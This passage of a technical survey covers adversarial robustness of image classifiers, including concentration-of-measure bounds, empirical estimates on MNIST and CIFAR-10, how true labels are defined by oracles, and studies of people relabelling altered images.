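The same inequality limits the error-region theorem, which requires e > α(b₁). With balanced classes and truth proximity at b₁, the theorem therefore applies only to classifiers that are wrong more than half the time. When it does apply to a good classifier, most true labels are unstable at the same budget, with t(b₁) > 1 − 2e. For standard normal inputs, the sharper isoperimetric bound gives the following figures, which hold whenever no class has probability above one half.

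| Ordinary error | Budget that forces an error-region risk of one half | Inputs whose true label that budget can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.28 | at least 80% |
| 1% | 2.33 | at least 98% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | at least 99.8% |

The error-region theorem remains true, and the mistakes it counts are real. But it no longer describes the usual attack, in which the change is too small to matter to a person. Once the allowed perturbation is large enough for concentration alone to raise the error from 1% to 50%, the attacker can turn nearly every input into a genuine member of another class.

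A result on transfer between classifiers supports the same conclusion. In the generator setting, the Fawzis show that when two classifiers rarely disagree, a single change to an image can alter both of their answers. Take an accurate h as one classifier and c as the other. With ten equally common classes and an ordinary error of 1%, for at least 96% of images some latent step of length at most 3 alters both the prediction and the true label. Other changes may alter only the prediction, but this theorem does not show that they exist.

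### Authors who apply the bounds to people

The Fawzis conclude that, in their setting, either small perturbations of natural images can fool people on any classification task, or people are stable and a smooth generator with a high-dimensional latent space cannot describe natural images. They see no contradiction between human stability and such a generator at 100 latent dimensions, because the bounds there are still large, but they warn that more dimensions could create one.

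Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, make the point about people explicitly. They count all possible n-by-n-pixel images equally and allow any division of them into classes. For every class that contains at most half of the images, changing a number of values proportional to n is enough to move nearly every image out of the class. For colour images 224 pixels square, changing about 630 of the 150,528 values is enough to move 99% of the class.

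To apply the theorem to people, they imagine a room where a person looks at a screen and gives each image a label or no label. A memory returns the earlier answer for any repeated image, so the room assigns one fixed answer to every image and the theorem applies. If the person leaves at least half of all images unlabelled, a reasonable assumption since most look like static, then 99% of the labelled images lose their label after about 630 changes. Most of the images a person would label therefore lie near the edge of what the person can recognise. This may not be true of the images a camera takes, because the count gives every possible image equal weight and photographs are a negligible share of them.

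*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* argues that ordinary concentration cannot give a meaningful limit on robustness because it does not depend on the function that assigns the true labels. Relatedly, if the true labels are known to be stable, the inequality above limits how concentrated the data can be.

### What the theorems still limit

The theorems are still informative. They bound every classifier on concentrated data, and for some tasks, such as recovering the original digit on a smudged cheque, they bound the right quantity.

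The same reasoning limits robust accuracy when there are two equally likely true classes. Any classifier gives one of the two labels to at most half of the inputs, and at most a share α(b) of the inputs can have that label and be farther than b from the other one. The other label is correct for at most half of the inputs, so robust accuracy is at most 1/2 + α(b). For normal inputs at a budget of 2.33, this limit is 51%, while a classifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%. A leaderboard for such data at that budget would therefore favor classifiers that nearly ignore their inputs.

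One way out that Shafahi and colleagues list is a classifier that answers "don't know" on most of the cube, so that its labelled regions are small. An attacker could still push images into the "don't know" region, which degrades the service without producing a wrong class.

### What human stability implies about images

The other reply is that the mathematics is correct but the assumption about the data is wrong. People recognise photographs despite small changes. If people are the oracle, t(b) is small at those budgets, so α(b) must be close to one half.

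Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, develop this reply. They start from the observation that people are a classifier with very good, though imperfect, robust accuracy, and ask what this implies about the data. Their answer uses volume. Suppose the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and some classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ at budget b. Then at least one class has a share 1 − δ of its probability in a set whose volume is at most

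C · exp(−nb),

where C is the volume of the region to which the classifier gives that class's label. Every input that is safe from attack lies at least b inside the region, and in high dimensions shaving a thin layer off a region removes almost all of its volume. For b = 0.1 and 3,072 dimensions, what remains is at most one part in 10¹³³.

Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", meaning that a class occupies a tiny volume. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localized" to avoid confusion. Localization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since two classes may occupy the same tiny set. Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier exists if the classes' sets are also far enough apart.

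In their example, the data lie on a sphere. The first class lies within 0.1 radians of a point P, with a density that rises without limit towards P. The second class is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and in high dimensions nearly all of it lies close to the equator, about 1.57 radians from P. Because the first class has an infinite peak density, the sphere bound of Shafahi and colleagues does not constrain it, and a boundary between the classes can leave a wide margin on both sides.

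The choice of definition still matters in this example. If the classifier's boundary is 0.8 radians from P in 784 dimensions and the attacker has a budget of 0.6, an input from the first class ends at most 0.7 radians from P, and practically all inputs from the second class stay beyond 0.8. The corrupted-instance risk is therefore almost zero. But the true class changes at 0.1 radians, so the attacker can move any first-class input into the second class's region while the classifier still predicts the first class. The error-region risk is therefore about one half, although the ordinary error is far below any rate that a test could detect.

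The appeal to human stability requires people's answers on every image within the budget of a photograph, and nobody has collected those. People have seen only small samples of altered images, and at some budgets their answers changed, as with the altered digits of Tramèr and colleagues. Stability under the tiny changes used in ordinary attacks is much more plausible, but it is evidence against strong concentration only at those budgets. The measurements in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) also suggest that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable.

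## Whether real images meet the theorems' assumptions

The concentration theorems cover distributions with a known formula, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. The distribution of photographs or handwritten digits has no known formula, so researchers have used samples from it to estimate how fast sets of images expand and how much volume each class of images fills.

### Estimating expansion from a sample

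The concentration function α(b) covers sets with a probability of at least one half, but a good classifier's error region has a probability of only a few per cent. The estimates therefore use a more direct quantity. Call it the forced risk:

ρ(e, b) = inf { Pr[E_b] : Pr[E] ≥ e }.

Every classifier with ordinary error of at least e has an error-region risk of at least ρ(e, b), and a classifier that errs exactly on the least expanding set attains this bound. For standard normal inputs, ρ(e, b) is the isoperimetric bound Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + b).

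One can estimate ρ from images by replacing the probability of a set with the share of sample images it contains, but searching over all possible sets then gives a meaningless answer. For example, 600 isolated images make up 1% of a sample of 60,000, and at a small budget their expansion contains hardly any other image. These 600 points have probability zero under the real distribution, because a new photograph never coincides exactly with an old one. The search has to be limited to sets simple enough that the sample shares of both the sets and their expansions are close to their true probabilities.

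In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans used two such families, unions of T balls for ℓ2 budgets and complements of unions of T boxes for ℓ∞ budgets. They proved that the estimate converges to the forced risk as T grows, provided the sample contains at least T⁴ images. When they tried regions defined by a neural network instead, the results on the training images did not generalize to new ones.

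Finding the exact best set within a family is still too hard, so the search uses a heuristic. For ℓ∞, the heuristic places the errors in the sparse parts of the image space.

1. For each training image, compute the ℓ1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences) to its 50th nearest neighbour. A small distance means that the image lies in a dense area.
2. Take the densest share q of the images and divide them into T clusters with k-means, a standard clustering method.
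3. Enclose each cluster in a box, and enlarge every box by b on each side.
4. Let the error region E be everything outside the enlarged boxes. An image inside one of the original boxes is at least b away from E, so the expansion of E contains at most the images outside the original boxes.
5. Adjust q by repeated halving until E contains just over the required share e of the images.

For ℓ2, the search places balls one at a time, each centred on a training image, and picks the ball whose expansion adds the fewest further images.

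On CIFAR-10, with a required error of 5% and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255, the search found a region that contained 5.9% of the test images and whose expansion contained 18.1%. On MNIST, with a required error of 1% and a limit of 0.3, the region it found contained 1.2% and the expansion 7.2%.

To compare with the best robust classifiers of the time, the four researchers repeated the search with e set close to each classifier's error. Madry and colleagues had trained the two ℓ∞ classifiers on altered images, and Schott and colleagues had built the ℓ2 one.

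| Images and budget | Classifier: ordinary error | Classifier: risk under attack | Region found: size | Region found: size after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.5 | 1.0% | 20.0% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

On CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most about 29 of the 53 percentage points of risk, so something else must account for at least 24. The researchers concluded that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. On MNIST with the ℓ∞ budget, the gap was so small that they considered the classifier close to the limit set by concentration.

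The comparison relies on truth proximity, because the classifiers' figures measure corrupted-instance risk while the expansions measure error-region risk. That assumption is plausible at 8/255 but less so at 0.3 on MNIST, where the attacker can shift each pixel by nearly a third of the range.

### Half-spaces expand less

A result of 18% on CIFAR-10 could reflect the images or a search that missed better regions. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, tested the box method on data where they could calculate the answer. They drew 30,000 points from the standard normal distribution in 784 dimensions and allowed an ℓ∞ budget of 1. For an error of 5%, the forced risk is 26%, but the box method's best region expanded to 90%. For an error of 50%, the forced risk is 84%, but every region the method found expanded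 to cover all the points.

They searched half-spaces instead, sets of the form w·x + a ≤ 0 with one weight in w for each pixel value. An attacker who changes every value by up to b can lower the weighted sum by at most b·‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance from an image x outside the half-space is therefore

(w·x + a) / ‖w‖₁

in the ℓ∞ metric. The expansion is another half-space, and one can count the images in it exactly.

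A half-space expands little if the images vary widely along w while ‖w‖₁ is small. The algorithm takes candidate directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a sample varies most. It raises the weights of each direction to various powers, sets a so that the half-space contains the required share of images, and keeps the half-space with the smallest expansion. On the normal data, the algorithm gave 26.4% where the true value is 25.95%, and 84.18% where it is 84.13%.

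For real images, the estimates on separate test sets fell sharply.

| Images | Required error | ℓ∞ budget | Expansion with boxes | Expansion with half-spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |

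The darkest 5% of photographs, judged by average pixel value, form a half-space that expands very little. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lower the average by at most about 3% of the pixel range, and the brightness of photographs varies far more than that, so only photographs that are already almost as dark can reach the region. A trained network's errors are evidently arranged differently, since attacks find an error close to so many images.

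The new figures show that the trained MNIST classifier with a risk of 10.7% was not close to the limit, contrary to the earlier reading. At a budget of 0.3, the minimum risk that concentration implies for a classifier with an error of about 1% is less than 2%. Prescott and colleagues concluded that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial vulnerability on these image sets.

### What a search over restricted sets can establish

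Any region that a search finds gives an upper limit on the forced risk, apart from sampling error, because the least expanding set expands no more than that region does. A search can therefore show that concentration does not force a given risk, but failing to find a slowly expanding region proves very little. For example, the box method gave 90% on normal data, where the true value was 26%.

Prescott and colleagues divide the error of such an estimate into three parts. The family of sets being searched may not contain the least expanding set, the search may miss the best set in the family, and the sample may misrepresent the distribution. The first two can only make the estimate too high, while sampling error can make it too high or too low. A richer family reduces the first error but needs more images to control the third. Half-spaces need relatively few. On the normally distributed data,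 about 1,000 samples brought the estimate to within one percentage point of the true value.

A better search could lower the estimates for the image sets only slightly. The forced risk can never be lower than the required error, so for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it lies between 5% and about 6.3%. The error-region theorem does not apply there to a classifier with an error of 5%, because its condition e > α(b₁) fails. The images farther than 8/255 from the half-space make up nearly 94% of the distribution, and expanding that set by 8/255 cannot reach the half-space, so α(8/255) is at least about 5%.

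Neither search uses labels, so the result has limited meaning for robust accuracy. The classifier that attains the forced risk agrees with the true labelling function c outside the half-space and errs inside it. Prescott and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to learn such a classifier without knowing c. A classifier can also have a low error-region risk even if small changes turn most cats into dogs, because its answer is allowed to change along with the true label. Robust accuracy requires the classes to lie far enough apart, which cannot be inferred from a region of dark photographs. An earlier method by Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal compares the classes, but according to Prescott and colleagues its bounds for ℓ∞ are too close to zero to be informative.

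### Classes that fill a tiny volume

The theorem of Pal and colleagues also involves the classes, because a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that most of its probability lies in a set of exponentially small volume.

The proof assumes that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, that the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of b and cannot leave the ball, and that some classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ.

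1. At least one class has a risk of at most δ. Let A be the set of points to which the classifier gives this class's label, and let S be the points of A that are farther than b from any other label. S contains at least 1 − δ of the class.
2. Every point within b of S lies in A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds from below the volume of an expanded set, then gives

   Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(S)^(1/n) + b·V^(1/n),

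   where V is the volume of the unit ball.
3. Since A lies inside the ball, V is at least Vol(A). Hence Vol(S) ≤ (1 − b)ⁿ · Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nb) · Vol(A).

If K classes are equally common, each has a risk of at most Kδ, and the argument applies to all of them.

The condition is easy to meet, even for a class that lies right next to another class. The cube of CIFAR-10 images fits in a ball of radius 27.7, so an ℓ2 budget of 0.49 becomes 0.018 after rescaling. S may then take up only about one part in 10²³ of the volume of A, but in 3,072 dimensions, shortening each side of a box by 1.8% shrinks its volume by about that factor.

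The sufficient condition therefore also requires separation. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class, and at most a share γ of the class lies within 2b of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a corrupted-instance risk of at most δ + γ. It labels every point within b of S_k as k, with a rule for points near more than one set. The distance is 2b because the attacker can move an input by up to b. An input in S_k that starts farther than 2b from every other set stays within b of S_k and farther than b from the others, so the classifier still labels it k.

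The sets may even cross. In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, input coordinates range from −1 to 1, except that the first is almost zero in one class and the second is almost zero in the other. The classes overlap only where both of these coordinates are near zero, and a robust classifier exists with a risk of about 2b, where b is the budget. At a budget of 0.01, the risk is about 2%.

Checking the sufficient condition directly would require knowing the distance between entire classes, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally intractable for real images.

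### Images at higher resolution

Most of these measurements use images 28 or 32 pixels on a side, but the theorems are about what happens as the dimension grows. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues published a study that varies the resolution and keeps the content fixed by shrinking the same images to several sizes. The images were photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed (VegSeed), photographs of 30 dishes (Food-30), and pictures from ten image generators, where the task is to name the generator (ResynthDB).

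To measure localisation, they drew a box around all the images of a class, aligned with the directions in which the class varies, and computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n.

The typical side of the box is then e^(−λ), with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the typical sides calculated from their average λ.

| Image set | One class, 32 × 32 | One class, 96 × 96 | Whole set, 32 × 32 | Whole set, 96 × 96 |
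|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Food-30 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| ResynthDB | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The sides shrink as the resolution rises, so the volume falls faster than exponentially with the dimension. This makes the peak density of a class so large that the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues gives no information.

The measured size of the effect may not be reliable. The box has zero volume unless a class has more images than each image has values (27,648 at 96 × 96 pixels), and VegSeed has only 300 images per class. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore produced at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing the originals, which they describe as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class. The box also comes out too small when the number of images barely exceeds the number of values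 per image. By a standard result on random matrices, 30,000 images of independent noise would give a typical side about a third too short at 96 × 96 pixels, but only 3% too short at 32 × 32. This bias accounts for only part of the measured decline.

Data can also become more localised without becoming easier to classify robustly. Shafahi and colleagues' enlarged MNIST digits occupy zero volume, yet the best attainable robustness grows only in proportion to the images' ℓ2 length. Ordinary networks were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks tolerated about twice the ℓ2 budget each time the resolution doubled, as expected from this scaling.

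Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked networks trained on images of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. At each size they trained 16 networks per image set, combining four architectures with four regimes: no defence, JPEG compression of the input, denoising, and training on altered images. Their attack followed the gradient until the prediction became wrong, and they recorded the mean squared change per value. Between the smallest and largest images, the change that was enough to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell by a factor of about 15 on VegSeed, 6 on Food-30 and 23 on ResynthDB.

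The total ℓ2 distance, which equals the square root of the mean squared change times the number of values, rose over the same range.

| Image set | Typical change per value, 64 px (of 255 levels) | Typical change per value, 400 px | Total ℓ2 change, 64 px | Total ℓ2 change, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

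"Easier" here means the attacker needs a smaller change relative to the image's size. If higher resolution only repeated pixels, as in enlarged MNIST, the change per value at the limit of robustness would stay the same and the total would grow 6.25-fold. If the images filled the cube evenly, concentration would keep the total roughly constant and the change per value would fall 6.25-fold. The measured changes per value fell by factors of 3.9, 2.4 and 4.8, between these two cases.

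A fall of this size does not establish that concentration is the cause, since the localisation estimates contradict the assumption that the space is evenly filled. The results for targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the new label, are also mixed. In a concentrated space, the extra change a targeted attack needs should vanish as the dimension grows. On VegSeed, the mean squared change for a targeted attack was 3.8 times that of an untargeted one for the smallest images and 2.3 times for the largest. The ratio also fell on Food-30, but it rose slightly on ResynthDB, from 3.5 to 3.9.

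Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the architecture of neural networks. The amount of training data may also matter, because the number of training images was the same at every resolution (about 3,600 for VegSeed) while the number of values in each image rose from 12,288 to 480,000. The experiment cannot rule out that a network trained on many more large images would be harder to fool.

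## Who or what supplies the true label

In the experiment with two concentric spheres, a point's distance from the origin determined its true label, even after an attack had moved the point. Digits and photographs have no such formula, so someone or something has to decide what an altered image shows. Researchers call this source of true labels the oracle and have proposed several kinds, which mostly give the same labels to ordinary images but often give different labels to altered ones.

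### Functions, machines and people

The simplest oracle is a function c that the analyst assumes to exist. This is enough for the concentration theorems, because their proofs don't require computing c at any particular point. But the assumption doesn't help someone determine whether a classifier mislabeled a particular altered image.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, include the oracle in their definition. They describe it as a decision process that generates the true labels for one task, with finite knowledge and without noise, and leave noisy oracles to later work. They call x' adversarial for x if the prediction changes, the oracle's label stays the same, and the two inputs are close by the oracle's measure of distance. A person reading a digit ignores the background pixels, for example, so changing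 them adds little to the distance. Most earlier papers left out the condition on the oracle's label. Wang, Gao and Qi point out that this is safe only if truth proximity holds, meaning that the label practically never changes within the allowed distance.

Their framework covers both human annotators, who serve as the oracle for images, and a virtual machine, which serves as the oracle for PDF files that may carry malware. The virtual machine opens each file and monitors what happens. In one attack they describe, a program kept modifying a malicious PDF until a learned detector classified it as harmless, while the virtual machine still labeled it malicious. Because the virtual machine can provide c(x') for every file the attacker makes, a tester can directly confirm an error in the error-region sense. Engineers still use learned detectors because they are faster.

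A distance aligned with the oracle would avoid the problems of pixel distances, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is at least as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. They call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images with the same true label than to any image with a different one. Anyone who had such a distance could store one labelled image per class and classify every new image correctly by giving it the label of the nearest stored one. Conversely, a perfect classifier yields an aligned distance of 0 between images with the same label and 1 between all others.

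The lemma doesn't rule out weaker distances that are still useful. A benchmark needs only a distance and a budget within which labels stay the same, and the ℓ∞ distance probably meets this requirement for changes of one or two grey levels.

### The most probable label

The Bayes-optimal classifier gives each input its most probable label under the data distribution. It is attractive as an oracle because the distribution determines the labels. But an input that the distribution never produces has no most probable label, and altered images are usually such inputs. Petersen and Zech therefore keep their ground-truth classifier separate from the Bayes-optimal one.

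They illustrate the difference with data on a line segment. As a numerical example, suppose every input lies on a vertical segment from height −1 to height 1, and the true label is the sign of the height. Suppose also that the classifier's boundary is a line through the middle of the segment, at an angle of only 6° to it. The classifier labels every input correctly except possibly the midpoint, so it is Bayes-optimal. The input at height 1 is 0.10 away from the classifier's boundary and 1 away from the true boundary. A mostly sideways step of slightly more than 0.10 changes the prediction, while the height only falls to 0.99. Nothing in the distribution makes this a mistake, because every way of labelling the points off the segment is equally Bayes-optimal.

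Petersen and Zech say that a distribution exhausts the domain if every input either can occur in the data or is irrelevant to the task. A Bayes-optimal classifier has no adversarial examples if the distribution exhausts the domain. It can have them if the distribution leaves out some relevant inputs, as it does beside the segment. The distribution of photographs also leaves out relevant inputs, such as the noisy panda from the first section.

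### Inputs without a label

Petersen and Zech give irrelevant inputs the value 0, and Tramèr and colleagues put them in a "garbage class". *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (Eykholt and Prakash, 2018) uses the value "non", for example when someone who may answer only "stop sign" or "cup" is shown a picture of a dog.

A classifier that must always return an ordinary label is wrong on every such input. If these errors counted, an attacker with a large enough budget could always succeed by erasing the image, and no classifier of this type could have a low error-region risk. All three works avoid this by ignoring attacks that produce nonsense inputs. Petersen and Zech require x and x' to share a relevant label, and Tramèr and colleagues measure the distance to the nearest input with a different proper label.

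The extra value also affects whether a mistake must have a correctly classified neighbour. Eykholt and Prakash call a classifier λ-resilient if no misclassified input lies within distance λ of a correctly classified input with the same true label. Suppose the images of a class form one connected region, so that any image can be gradually changed into any other without leaving the class. A resilient classifier must then get the whole region right or the whole region wrong, because if it were right in one part and wrong in another, the two parts would come arbitrarily close to each other.

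Irrelevant inputs can split a class into separate regions. In a letter-reading task, a capital A and a lower-case a have the same label. If every shape between them is unreadable, a classifier can misread all capital As, read all lower-case ones correctly, and still be resilient at any distance shorter than the gap. Petersen and Zech also conclude, from their own definition, that a classifier that makes mistakes need not have adversarial examples, even when the distribution covers the whole domain.

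### A panel that must agree

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which attackers may submit any image, however far it is from a labelled one. A submission may therefore have no label to copy, so people judge each one. The task is to tell birds from bicycles. An attack succeeds if every judge agrees that the image obviously shows a bird and the model confidently answers "bicycle", or the other way round. Images on which the judges disagree don't count. The model may abstain on any submitted image, but to enter the contest it must label at least 80% of a set of ordinary images and get all of those right.

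Because the judges must be unanimous, a confirmed error is hard to dispute, but many images never receive a label, and a larger panel leaves more of them unlabelled. If each judge independently gives the obvious answer 95% of the time, three judges are unanimous on 86% of images and ten judges on only 60%. Human labelling is also slow. The organisers planned to accept at most ten attacks per team per day because people had to look at each one. Defenders could also appeal against the judges' decision.

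The oracles differ most clearly on inputs that the data distribution never produces. Suppose an attacker starts from a handwritten 3 and makes three such images.

| Oracle | 3 with grey speckles | Grey blend of a 3 and an 8 | Pure static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed function with ten values | 3 | some digit, but nobody knows which | some digit, but nobody knows which |
| Bayes-optimal classifier | undefined | undefined | undefined |
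| One human annotator | 3 | 3 or 8, depending on the person | a guess |
| Labelling with an extra value | 3 | 3, 8 or "none" | "none" |
| Unanimous panel | 3 | probably no label | no label |

### Can people have adversarial examples?

If the true label c(x') is defined as whatever people answer when they see x', people cannot be wrong, and their error-region risk is zero at every budget. The claim that people are robust to adversarial examples would then be true by definition, so no experiment could test it. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, attribute this objection to Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, who argued against putting human perception into the definition.

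Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks that transfer from one network to another, an effect known since 2013, would work on people. They adapted their method to the early stages of human vision. Images that transferred strongly between models also influenced the answers of people who had limited time to look.

This result is compatible with letting people define the true label, if the oracle is a person with unlimited time. The classifier h is then the answer someone gives after a glimpse, and c is the answer the same person gives with unlimited time. These are different functions, so the error region need not be empty.

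An oracle that takes the true label from a person with unlimited time cannot count that person's answer as a mistake. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of altered image. Images made by attacking ordinary networks fool people only when time is short, but those made by attacking networks trained for robustness can mislead people even with extra time. If an unhurried person sees a dog in what used to be a picture of a horse, the oracle returns "dog", and calling that an error requires a different oracle.

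Facts about the world could supply the true label. Henderson and colleagues mention "the dress", a photograph of a garment whose colours people perceive differently. The garment's real colours did not depend on what viewers saw, so some viewers were wrong. Similarly, a biopsy can show that a radiologist misread a scan. But such facts are about the original input. No patient produced the altered scan, so its only possible factual label is c(x), the label of the patient whose scan the attacker changed. An oracle based on facts therefore leads back to the corrupted-instance definition.

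The circularity isn't a problem for the other two definitions. Under both, a perfect classifier has a risk of t(b), which here is the probability that some change within the budget alters people's answer. Experiments can estimate t(b), and it could be high. Pal and colleagues argue that we can learn something about images from human robustness. Their argument uses the corrupted-instance risk, so it isn't circular, but it depends on a measurement of t(b).

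### What the labels cost a learner

Gourdeau and colleagues call the error-region definition "exact in the ball" because the classifier must match the true label of every point in the ball of radius b around x. They call the corrupted-instance definition "constant in the ball" because the classifier must return the single label c(x) for every point in the ball. A learner that aims to satisfy the constant-in-the-ball definition needs labels only for the original inputs.

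Adversarial training works this way. It adjusts the network to minimise the average, over the training images, of

max { loss(h(x'), y) : x' within distance b of x },

where y is the recorded label of x. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million images, each altered by a ten-step attack, and the label y came free with each one. If one person had labelled the altered images at five seconds each, eight hours a day and every day of the year, the work would have taken about 240 years. Copying labels has its own cost, because some copies are wrong. Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary evidence that training attacks also produce images that no longer fit their labels, and the network then learns the wrong answer for them.

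A learner that aims for exactness needs the true labels of inputs it has not seen. As an earlier section showed, if it can ask for the label of any 100-bit string, it can identify a monotone conjunction (a rule that outputs 1 when certain bits are all on) with 100 questions. People cannot label arbitrary images in this way, because most possible images look like static. Gourdeau and colleagues have therefore also studied local queries, which let a learner ask only about inputs near its training examples.

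Much depends on the query radius. Suppose the target is a conjunction of 5 unknown bits out of 100, and the data consist of a single string with all bits off. The rule "always 0" makes no errors on this data, but an attacker who may flip 5 bits can switch on exactly the target's 5 bits. The true label is then 1, so the rule's error-region risk is 1.

1. If the learner may ask about strings up to 4 flips away, every answer is 0, and it learns nothing.
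2. If it may ask about strings up to 5 flips away, exactly one of the 75,287,520 strings with five bits on has the label 1. The learner may have to ask about nearly all of them.
3. Now let the learner submit a whole classifier to an oracle that returns a mistake within 5 flips whenever one exists. If the learner submits "always 0", it receives the string with the target's five bits on, and one question has been enough.

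People can answer the second kind of question by looking at one altered image and naming the digit. They cannot answer the third kind, because they would have to know the label of every image within the budget. Attack programs search the whole neighbourhood, but they look for outputs that differ from a copied label.

### People relabel altered digits

Truth proximity justifies copying labels, and researchers can test this assumption by showing people altered images. Tramèr and colleagues showed digits to 40 people, who each labelled 50 unmodified MNIST digits and 50 altered ones. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit, as with the pixel-count images described earlier. The researchers generated alterations automatically, and one of them also made 50 by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

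| Alteration | Images whose label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Few pixels, automatic (about 26 pixels on average) | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The control images were easy. All labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The figures for altered images are less exact than they look. For the few-pixel alterations, the text gives 55 images with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without agreement, a total of 107 when there were only 100 images. An earlier report of the study by Jacobsen and colleagues gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, which total 100, but its table gives 55% for the new label. The earlier report also gives both 14 and 21 successes for the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The 40 people gave 2,000 labels to altered digits, which is fewer than seven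 per image if the labels were spread evenly over the 300 automatic images.

Even the lower counts rule out truth proximity at these budgets. At 0.3, the usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST, a researcher with an image editor could change how other people labeled about a quarter of the digits, and at 0.4 nearly all of them. These are low estimates of t(b), since a better attacker might have changed more.

Zhang and colleagues proved that their certified classifier keeps the correct original label on at least 87% of MNIST test images under any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4. It returned the original label on 96% of the 100 automatic alterations at that budget, but agreed with the human labellers on only 63%. It agreed with them on 12% of the images altered by hand. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the classifier's label stays the same, and people had changed their labels for many of these images.

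Other robust networks did worse than an undefended one on the images that people had relabelled. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the undefended network gave the new label for 51% of them, while a classifier by Schott and colleagues with a robust accuracy of 60% at that budget gave it for 8%. Networks trained to withstand larger perturbations gave the new label less often.

Tramèr and colleagues use a simple model to explain why ordinary test sets do not reveal this. Suppose the first number in an input is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label. The second number is +1 or −1, and in the cleaned-up data that researchers collect, its sign matches the first number's 99% of the time. An attacker may change every number by up to 0.99. A classifier that looks only at the second number gives the same answer under any such attack, so its robust accuracy is 99%. The oracle, used as a classifier, has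 a robust accuracy of zero, because the attacker can move the first number from 0.5 to −0.49. MNIST may contain features like the second number. The count of pixels brighter than one half presumably has little to do with being an 8 in general, but in MNIST it predicts the 8s fairly well, and changing pixels by 0.4 hardly affects the count.

### People relabel altered photographs

Bartoldson and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Their best network had an ordinary accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. The robust accuracy was a record when they published it in 2024, about seven percentage points above the best result of 2021. Under attack, the network therefore misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as low or high.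 The three people then labelled the unaltered versions.

On average, the people gave the original label for about 64% of the attacked images, and GPT-4 did so for 44%. If both had also been right about the 7,371 images they did not see, the people's accuracy would have been 90.46% and GPT-4's 85.31%.

The alterations account for only part of the shortfall of 9.5 percentage points. Accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones, so people also misread between 11% and 15% of the originals, depending on whether "25%" means percentage points or a proportion. By that calculation, the alterations account for about six points of the shortfall. The originals were hard to read partly because CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and these particular ones were also hard for the network to classify.

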